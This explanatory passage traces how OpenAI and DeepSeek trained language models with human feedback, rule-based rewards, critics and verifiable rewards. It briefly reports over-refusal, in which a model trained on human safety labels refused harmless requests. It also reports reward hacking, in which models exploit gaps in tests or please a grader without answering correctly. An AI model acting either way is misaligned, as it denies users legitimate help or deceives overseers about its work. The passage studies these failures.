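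### The Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation from January 2023, described another kind of human labour behind ChatGPT. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. About three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled the passages.

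These labels were used to train a program to detect toxic text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company eventually built the detector into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data. The workers in Perrigo's account were therefore not the trainers who ranked ChatGPT's replies. Rankings change how the chatbot itself behaves, while toxicity labels are used to train a separate classifier, which can filter out an output without changing the chatbot.

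The dates also suggest that Sama's labeling was separate from the ranking of chatbot replies. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The ranked replies came from a chatbot built on a model that finished training only in early 2022.

Perrigo found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover overheads and supervisors' salaries. Three workers said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama had been responsible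 for pay and mental health support.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early. It said it did so after OpenAI asked for illegal categories of images for a separate pilot project. Perrigo judged that project unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI called the request a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images.

Perrigo's article does not identify who ranked ChatGPT's replies or what they earned. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and Perrigo could not establish whether other firms had worked on the project. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had named the companies it used to find labellers.

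## 2023–2024: GPT-4, rewards written as rules, and the end of published training details

OpenAI had released ChatGPT without a paper. It published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) deals mainly with what the model can do. In the report, OpenAI said it was withholding details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

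The attached system card outlines the post-training in the same three steps as InstructGPT. OpenAI credited a "reward model lead" by name but did not disclose the reward model's size, the number of rankings or the strength of the KL penalty.

The system card also describes a new source of comparisons, which was GPT-4 itself. To discourage the model from adding made-up details when it should use only the text in a prompt, OpenAI did the following:

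1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. GPT-4 listed everything in the answer that it judged to be made up.
3. GPT-4 rewrote the answer without those parts and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times.
4. If the check found nothing, the original and the rewrite joined the reward model's training data, with the rewrite as the better answer.

For questions about the wider world, OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and collected further human comparisons.

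### Exam scores before and after post-training

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 both before and after post-training. The average barely moved, although individual scores did:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
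| Average of all 28 | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. Many of these changes are probably due to chance, since the drop in microeconomics amounts to four questions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

The set-up suited the base model because each prompt included solved questions with explanations. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on essays and other free responses, because its prompts for those probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The result therefore concerns what GPT-4 knew, and is little evidence of how useful it was to someone typing a request without solved examples. It is also limited to training on human preferences. OpenAI's later reasoning models, trained with far more reinforcement learning, reopened the question of whether such training adds ability.

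Truthfulness changed more with RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data included questions from the test.

### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that gives each of its answers to 100 multiple-choice questions a 70% probability of being correct is well calibrated if 70 of them are correct. If it gave each answer 95% and still got 70 right, it would be overconfident, though its exam score would be the same.

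OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and counted how many in each group were correct. Probability and accuracy matched closely for the base model, but much less well after post-training.

OpenAI did not explain the change, but the reward itself offers a plausible cause. Imagine a question on which the base model gives the four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and suppose these are the true chances of each being correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward for choosing an option equals its chance of being correct. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the best possible policy works out as follows:

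| Option | Chance of being correct | Base model's probability | Probability after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 97.2% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 2.3% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |

The model still picks A and is right 70% of the time. But training rewards it for picking the likeliest answer and not for keeping its probabilities accurate, so its confidence rises to 97%. A developer who sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human checker would have caught the base model's mistakes on such questions, but would now miss them.

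OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration before and after all of post-training, so supervised fine-tuning may have caused some of the decline.

### Rules for refusing

Training on human rankings had also left GPT-4's refusals inconsistent. An early version explained how to make a bomb but refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, replying that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to gaps in its instructions to labellers.

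OpenAI's remedy was what it called a rule-based reward model, which was GPT-4 with a written rubric and no extra training. It was given an answer from the model being trained, and sometimes the prompt, and chose the rubric description that fit best. In a published example, option A was a brief apology and refusal without reasons or the word "we", while other options covered refusals that cited a policy and various kinds of harmful content. OpenAI rewarded refusals on prompts that asked for something harmful and answers on prompts it knew to be safe.

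The example shows how easily a rubric can go wrong. It required the classifier to write the letter of its choice before explaining it, but also prohibited stating the answer at the outset. A language model writes in order, so an explanation written after the letter cannot improve the choice.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also had a different base model, more safety prompts and new demonstrations of refusals, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the rules.

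Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, came closer to isolating it. They had seen how human labels could go astray. When ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some labellers preferred those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to users elsewhere. The OpenAI team's method replaces one broad judgement with many small ones:

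1. Researchers write short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". There were 21 in all.
2. A language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and gives a probability that each statement is true.
3. A program combines these probabilities into the chances that the answer belongs to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with faults of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed.
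4. The program multiplies every statement's probability and every class's probability by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary reward model's score.
5. PPO trains the policy on the total.

In symbols, for a prompt p and an answer c,

R_total(p, c) = R_preference(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where φᵢ are the probabilities and wᵢ their weights. The desired class depends on the request. For criminal advice it is a plain refusal, for someone in distress a gentler one that acknowledges their feelings, and for a harmless request a helpful answer.

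### A refusal with weights

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank login page to steal passwords. Mu and colleagues tried simple hand-set weights of 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with faults of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for a disallowed one. The other numbers below are invented. The preference scores come from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, so it scores the fake page highest.

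| Answer | Preference score | Grader's classes | Rule reward | Total | Total with rule reward × 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 90% ideal, 10% faults of style | +0.93 | 1.43 | 4.51 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | 10% faults of style, 90% unacceptable | −0.27 | 0.73 | −0.15 |
| The fake page | 3.0 | 5% unacceptable, 95% disallowed | −0.97 | 2.03 | −1.16 |

The rule reward for the plain refusal is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.93. At these weights, the rule rewards put the answers in the correct order, but the differences between them are too small to outweigh the preference scores, so training would still favour the fake page. Multiplying the rule reward by 4.3 corrects the order.

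Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights in their main experiments. For about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote one ideal answer, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. For each pair in which one answer should rank above the other, the loss was

max( 0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better) )

The loss for a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. In the example, 4.3 is roughly the smallest multiplier that brings the loss to zero for all three pairs. The real procedure fits a separate weight for every statement and class, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

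### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

Mu and colleagues compared three models similar in size to GPT-4. One learned only from data on helpfulness, another also from human safety labels, and a third from the rules. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
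|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained on human labels refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball. An earlier version refused every harmless request in the test. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons, but too few of them ranked a refusal below a helpful answer. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as good answers. Mu and colleagues had to add about 50 kinds of refusal as bad examples to get a usable baseline. With a written rule, the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

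The F1 score gives equal weight to the two percentages it combines, which favours the model trained with rules. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, that model produced disallowed content in 4.0% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. With two other automatic classifiers, the ratio was about four to one. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

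The rules needed much less human work. The researchers labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions, and a model trained on the same number of human safety labels did slightly worse on both measures. In another test, they kept the model-written ideal refusals for supervised fine-tuning but removed the rules from the reward. Safety improved less than with the full method, so including the rules in the reward improved safety beyond what imitation alone achieved.

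The approach depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly, which is worse than chance. Any bias in the grader also enters the reward, and the team's automatic tests partly relied on the same kind of grader. Mu and colleagues cautioned that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks. For example, it is harder to write a rule that defines a good essay than one that bans slang. OpenAI later extended training on written safety rules to its reasoning models.

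### A critic for the trainers

Code is also hard for people to judge, because a program can look right and still fail. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help human judges. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes comments on specific passages of the answer.

One test task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get round this check with a folder outside "/safedir" whose name starts with the same characters.

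The difficulty in training such a critic is that the people rating its comments may not know where the errors are either. The researchers' solution was to plant some:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described it as if reviewing a colleague's work.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor compared three model-written critiques and their own description, rating each for overall quality and for whether it caught the bug.
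4. A reward model learned from these ratings, and PPO trained the critic against it.

Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse. Contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to check them against, which probably gave the reward model poorer data.

The critic also used its reward model when writing critiques. It produced 28 candidates, and a program chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage discussed. With a larger bonus, the critic finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms.

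Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The reviewers came from the same pool as ChatGPT's trainers, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs.

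CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a trainer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may sway a reviewer. Even so, some of the labels used to train ChatGPT were evidently wrong.

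McAleese and colleagues did not train a new assistant on the improved labels, because that would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, and acknowledged that a critic with consistent biases could make the labels worse.

### Competition, safety and reproducible science

OpenAI published both methods in detail, and Mu and colleagues also released code and example data. But both teams tested research models. Mu and colleagues' largest model had a "greatly reduced data mix" compared with GPT-4, and McAleese and colleagues trained theirs with significantly less data and compute than the ChatGPT that customers used. After GPT-4, outsiders could learn how an OpenAI method worked, but not how much of it had gone into a product.

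OpenAI withheld the training details partly for competitive reasons, since a rival could save money by copying a method that worked. It also worried that its releases might compromise safety by speeding up a race in which companies lowered their standards. It asked forecasters how to launch GPT-4 without doing this, and they recommended waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly. OpenAI did not report a forecast of what withholding the training details would achieve.

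Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argued that transparency promotes competition, helps to limit harm and makes companies easier to hold to account. They found that AI companies often published test results with too little detail for others to reproduce them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. They did not settle when transparency really conflicts with other values or what it costs.

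Withholding training details hinders research. For example, outside researchers can't determine whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning made GPT-4 overconfident, because OpenAI published neither the model from between the two stages nor enough detail to build a similar one. The safety argument for secrecy is also weaker for some details than for others. Knowing the compute and architecture could help someone build a dangerous model, but OpenAI also withheld the number of rankings and the pay of the people who made them, and it is harder to see the danger in publishing those.

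### OpenAI's place in the transparency index

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including the wages of data workers and the compute used in training. The average score in the first edition was 37. Meta led with 54, and Fortune (2023) summed up the results as "everyone failed". OpenAI had declined to describe GPT-4's training seven months earlier, but it was among the four companies that scored well above the average.

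The average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Among the six companies scored every year, it dropped from second to fifth, ahead of only Meta, which scored 31 according to Stanford HAI. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a reward programme for reporting flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it also disclosed information that OpenAI did not.

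OpenAI submitted its own report on o3 for this edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

Some of the 14 points may reflect a harder test, because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and raised the standard for several. The index also covers much besides training, including security and government contracts, so it is only a rough measure of openness about reinforcement learning. Several of its questions are relevant, covering the objective of every training stage, the instructions given to people who produce training data, and those people's pay and location. OpenAI had published most of this for InstructGPT, though not the pay.

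## 2024–2025: o1 and o3, rewarded for correct answers after long reasoning

Two months after withholding GPT-4's training details, OpenAI published a detailed experiment on how to reward a model for mathematical reasoning. It built its next family of models around such reasoning. The first, o1, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview version in September 2024 and published detailed results, but said little about how the reinforcement learning worked. The fullest public account of a similar method comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

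### Marking every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. The model is trained to predict whether the final answer is right in outcome supervision, and whether each step is right in process supervision.

One of their problems is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than three times the numerator. In a correct solution, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 becomes 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. Suppose another solution has a mistake in expanding the bracket, which gives 5x = 6x − 7 and the answer 7. Outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong, while process supervision marks the first steps right and the faulty line wrong. If a solution reached 14 through two errors that cancelled out, outcome supervision would mark it right.

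A program can check the final answers, but people had to judge the steps. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because each contained an error that the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

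The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77, while a solution with four steps at 0.99 and a fifth at 0.30 scores 0.29.

In the main test, the reward models chose among many solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

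The researchers had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so they repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both. The large process-supervised model labelled these solutions in place of humans. Process supervision gave better results with every amount of data tested. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found little difference between the methods, so the advantage may depend on harder problems or more labels.

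Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A policy trained against that reward model might learn to write steps that only look right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection, calling such a reward model a learned judge that is as open to gaming as any other. Lightman later worked on o1 and discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1's training scored individual steps.

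### OpenAI's account of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training in only a few sentences. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. Two graphs show its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rising with compute, one with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other with the compute spent on thinking about each problem. Both graphs use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute.

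OpenAI published these scores for the 2024 exam:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

(The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12%.) When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 of o1's answers, the score rose to 93%.

The comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI did not disclose what else differed between the models. The graph of accuracy against training compute is better evidence, because it shows how the same model's accuracy changes as its reinforcement learning continues.

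Human trainers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that depend mainly on language.

OpenAI also decided to show users a summary of the chain of thought and keep the original hidden, partly for competitive advantage.

### A learned strategy against a hand-made one

In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers compared two ways of getting more out of a reasoning model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, they gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and built a selection procedure around it. This system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

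1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into one cluster.
3. A scoring formula ranked the programs, using a learned scoring function and their failures on the tests. The researchers had tuned its penalties on earlier contests.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

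With o3, the successor to o1, the researchers dropped nearly all of this. They sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

| System | Choice of programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-made procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
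| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, the hand-made procedure raised o1-ioi's rating from 1,807 to 2,214, while o3 reached 2,724 without such a procedure.

The researchers found that o3 had developed its own method of checking its work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, then compared that program's outputs with the original solution's on small inputs.

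The researchers concluded that such learned techniques had made the hand-made procedure unnecessary. That is plausible, but o3 also had much more training compute than o1, and they did not measure how much o3's self-checking contributed. The o1-ioi score came from the live contest, whereas OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems afterwards and reported that the contest took place after o3's training data ended.

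By late 2026, these tests no longer separate the leading models. The smaller of OpenAI's two freely downloadable gpt-oss models had already scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI with the larger model by generating many programs, then clustering and ranking them, much as o1-ioi had (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). Hand-designed selection methods can therefore still help a weaker model.

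### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest public equivalent to o1's training. Nature later published a version as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without any supervised fine-tuning.

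The main, verifiable reward was 1 if an automatic check found the answer or program correct and 0 if not. A second reward of equal weight required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

Training could skip supervised fine-tuning only because correct answers were not extremely rare at the start, when the model already solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. By the end it solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was taken as its answer.

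R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after about 8,000 updates. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for R1-Zero to imitate, but its pretraining data contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened habits the base model already had, a possibility that researchers studied in 2025.

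### Comparing four attempts

R1-Zero's training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Where PPO relies on a value model, GRPO has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

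Suppose the policy attempts the fraction problem four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) ≈ 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 7, from a badly expanded bracket | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| −14, from a sign error | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 35, the denominator | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

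Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Guo and colleagues did not specify which divisor they used.

Every token in the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73, even if some of its steps were pointless. Every token in the rollout that ended in 7 has an advantage of −0.58, including those in the correct lines before the error. Process supervision could score those correct lines separately from the error.

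Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If two of the four attempts are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If three are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.58 and the incorrect one gets −1.73. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87.

If a group's attempts all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is then zero, so programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

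After calculating the advantages, GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty. Its main practical benefit is that it needs no value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. Guo and colleagues also argued that long reasoning makes it especially hard for a value model to predict the final reward from the early part of a response, because a chain of thought may begin with an error and correct it 5,000 tokens later.

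PPO can still work here. In DeepSeek's test on MATH with a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting, but came close after tuning. Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt, because it estimates the advantage entirely by comparing samples within the group.

### Making the reasoning readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model intended for users, in four stages:

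1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought, which DeepSeek made largely by having people and another model rewrite R1-Zero's.
2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly sampled from the model produced by stage 2, and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
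4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks for reasoning and with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows one test of mathematics and one of open-ended requests, for which another language model judged the answers:

| Model | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
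| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| After stage 4 | 79.8 | 92.3 |

The model from stage 1 wrote more useful answers than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. Stage 2 recovered most of that loss. Stage 4, which included rewards based on preferences, brought the largest gain of the three later stages on open-ended requests.

The finished R1 performed about as well as the December 2024 version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and had a Codeforces rating of 2,029, compared with 79.2% and 2,061 for o1. DeepSeek's training method is therefore one way to reach o1's level, but OpenAI may have used a different one.

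### What is known of OpenAI's method

OpenAI disclosed a little more in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It trained them with "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3" (CoT means chain of thought) on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. The training also taught them to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that developers supply.

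A user can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning by writing the level in the instructions. On the 2025 AIME without tools, the larger model scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. The smaller model averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem.

The model card does not name the algorithm or explain how OpenAI scored the rollouts. Releasing the weights lets outsiders study the trained model, but it does not reveal the rewards that produced it. The table separates OpenAI's disclosures from reasonable guesses:

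| Part of the method | Disclosed by OpenAI | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approach | Large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought | |
| Source of the reward | No description for o1, o3 or gpt-oss | Largely automatic checks, given the kinds of problem involved |
| Algorithm | Not named | A policy-gradient method related to PPO or GRPO |
| Rewards for single steps | Not disclosed | Possible, but without direct evidence |
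| Example reasoning before reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | Likely, since DeepSeek needed it for readability |
| Tools | o1 learned to run code, gpt-oss also to browse | |
| Pressure on the chain of thought | No training of o1's reasoning to follow policies or please users, and no direct pressure on gpt-oss's | |

The safest of these inferences is that OpenAI used verifiable rewards. It demonstrated o1 on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and it sold customers a form of reinforcement learning in which a grader scores each response. It is much less certain that OpenAI chose GRPO over PPO, since DeepSeek itself found that a well-tuned PPO could nearly match GRPO.

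### How this differs from RLHF

InstructGPT and R1-Zero are the best-documented examples of the two approaches:

| | InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Model of labellers' rankings | Check of the answer and its format |
| Longest possible rollout | Under 2,048 tokens, including the prompt | 65,536 tokens late in training |
| Total rollouts | About 256,000 | About 5.3 million |
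| Baseline for the advantage | Value model | Average of 16 attempts |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |

DeepSeek also weakened R1-Zero's KL penalty by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the penalty never tied the policy to the original base model for long. InstructGPT's researchers needed a stronger tie to limit over-optimisation of their reward model, whereas a program that compares an answer such as 14 with the known answer has no learned errors to exploit.

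DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates with rewards from automatic checks. But when the researchers trained a model against their helpfulness reward model, the trained model's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces problems fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 updates of R1's training.

Automatic checks can also reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, especially when guessing is easy. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. On a question with four options, random guessing would earn a reward in about 4 of 16 attempts, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

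A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so it does not discourage guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without web access answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, and left only 5% unanswered. OpenAI attributed the errors to the limited knowledge of smaller models. The reward may have contributed, but OpenAI did not publish a test of this.

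The checks can be incomplete. If a set of tests misses a bug, a faulty program can earn full reward. For some of its programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, then discarded tests that known correct programs failed and kept tests that exposed known faulty programs. Models can also learn to exploit gaps in tests deliberately, and OpenAI later caught its own models doing so.

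Answers to many tasks are difficult or slow to check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. For writing, it still relied on human judgement and reward models.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning for customers

OpenAI previewed a version of this training for customers in December 2024. It later opened the service to verified organisations, for o4-mini only, according to Chris McKay in Maginative. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which can be a text comparison, a Python program, another language model or a combination of these. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several responses to each prompt, scores them and applies policy-gradient updates. This resembles GRPO, but OpenAI did not say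 whether the service compares the responses with one another.

In its worked example, OpenAI trains o4-mini to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each response has a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. An exact text comparison scores the verdict, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each score counts for half of the reward.

One question is whether the company encrypts data while sending it. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the right verdict is "needs review". Suppose o4-mini answers "yes" and explains that the company encrypts data both when sending it and when storing it. The verdict scores 0 and the explanation scores 0.5 under OpenAI's instructions to the grader, so the total reward is 0.25. A response with the right verdict and an explanation that a review is needed scores 1.

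OpenAI told customers that training works only if the model already succeeds at the task some of the time. It also advised them to choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess. Its own example follows this advice only partly, since a random verdict is right a third of the time. OpenAI also recommended inspecting the trained model before use, in case it had learned to get high scores from the grader without answering correctly.

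Early customers used the service to generate code that had to pass tests, to extract facts into a fixed format and to apply complicated rules. Training cost about $100 an hour in the examples VentureBeat published.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. New customers can no longer join, and existing ones can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft offers the same kind of training for o4-mini through its own cloud service and was still expanding it in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

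## 2025–2026: How large reinforcement learning has become and whether it adds new ability

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for any later GPT model, though it has made a few statements about how much reinforcement learning compute has grown. Outsiders have made estimates, some little better than guesses. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining.

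### What OpenAI has said about scale

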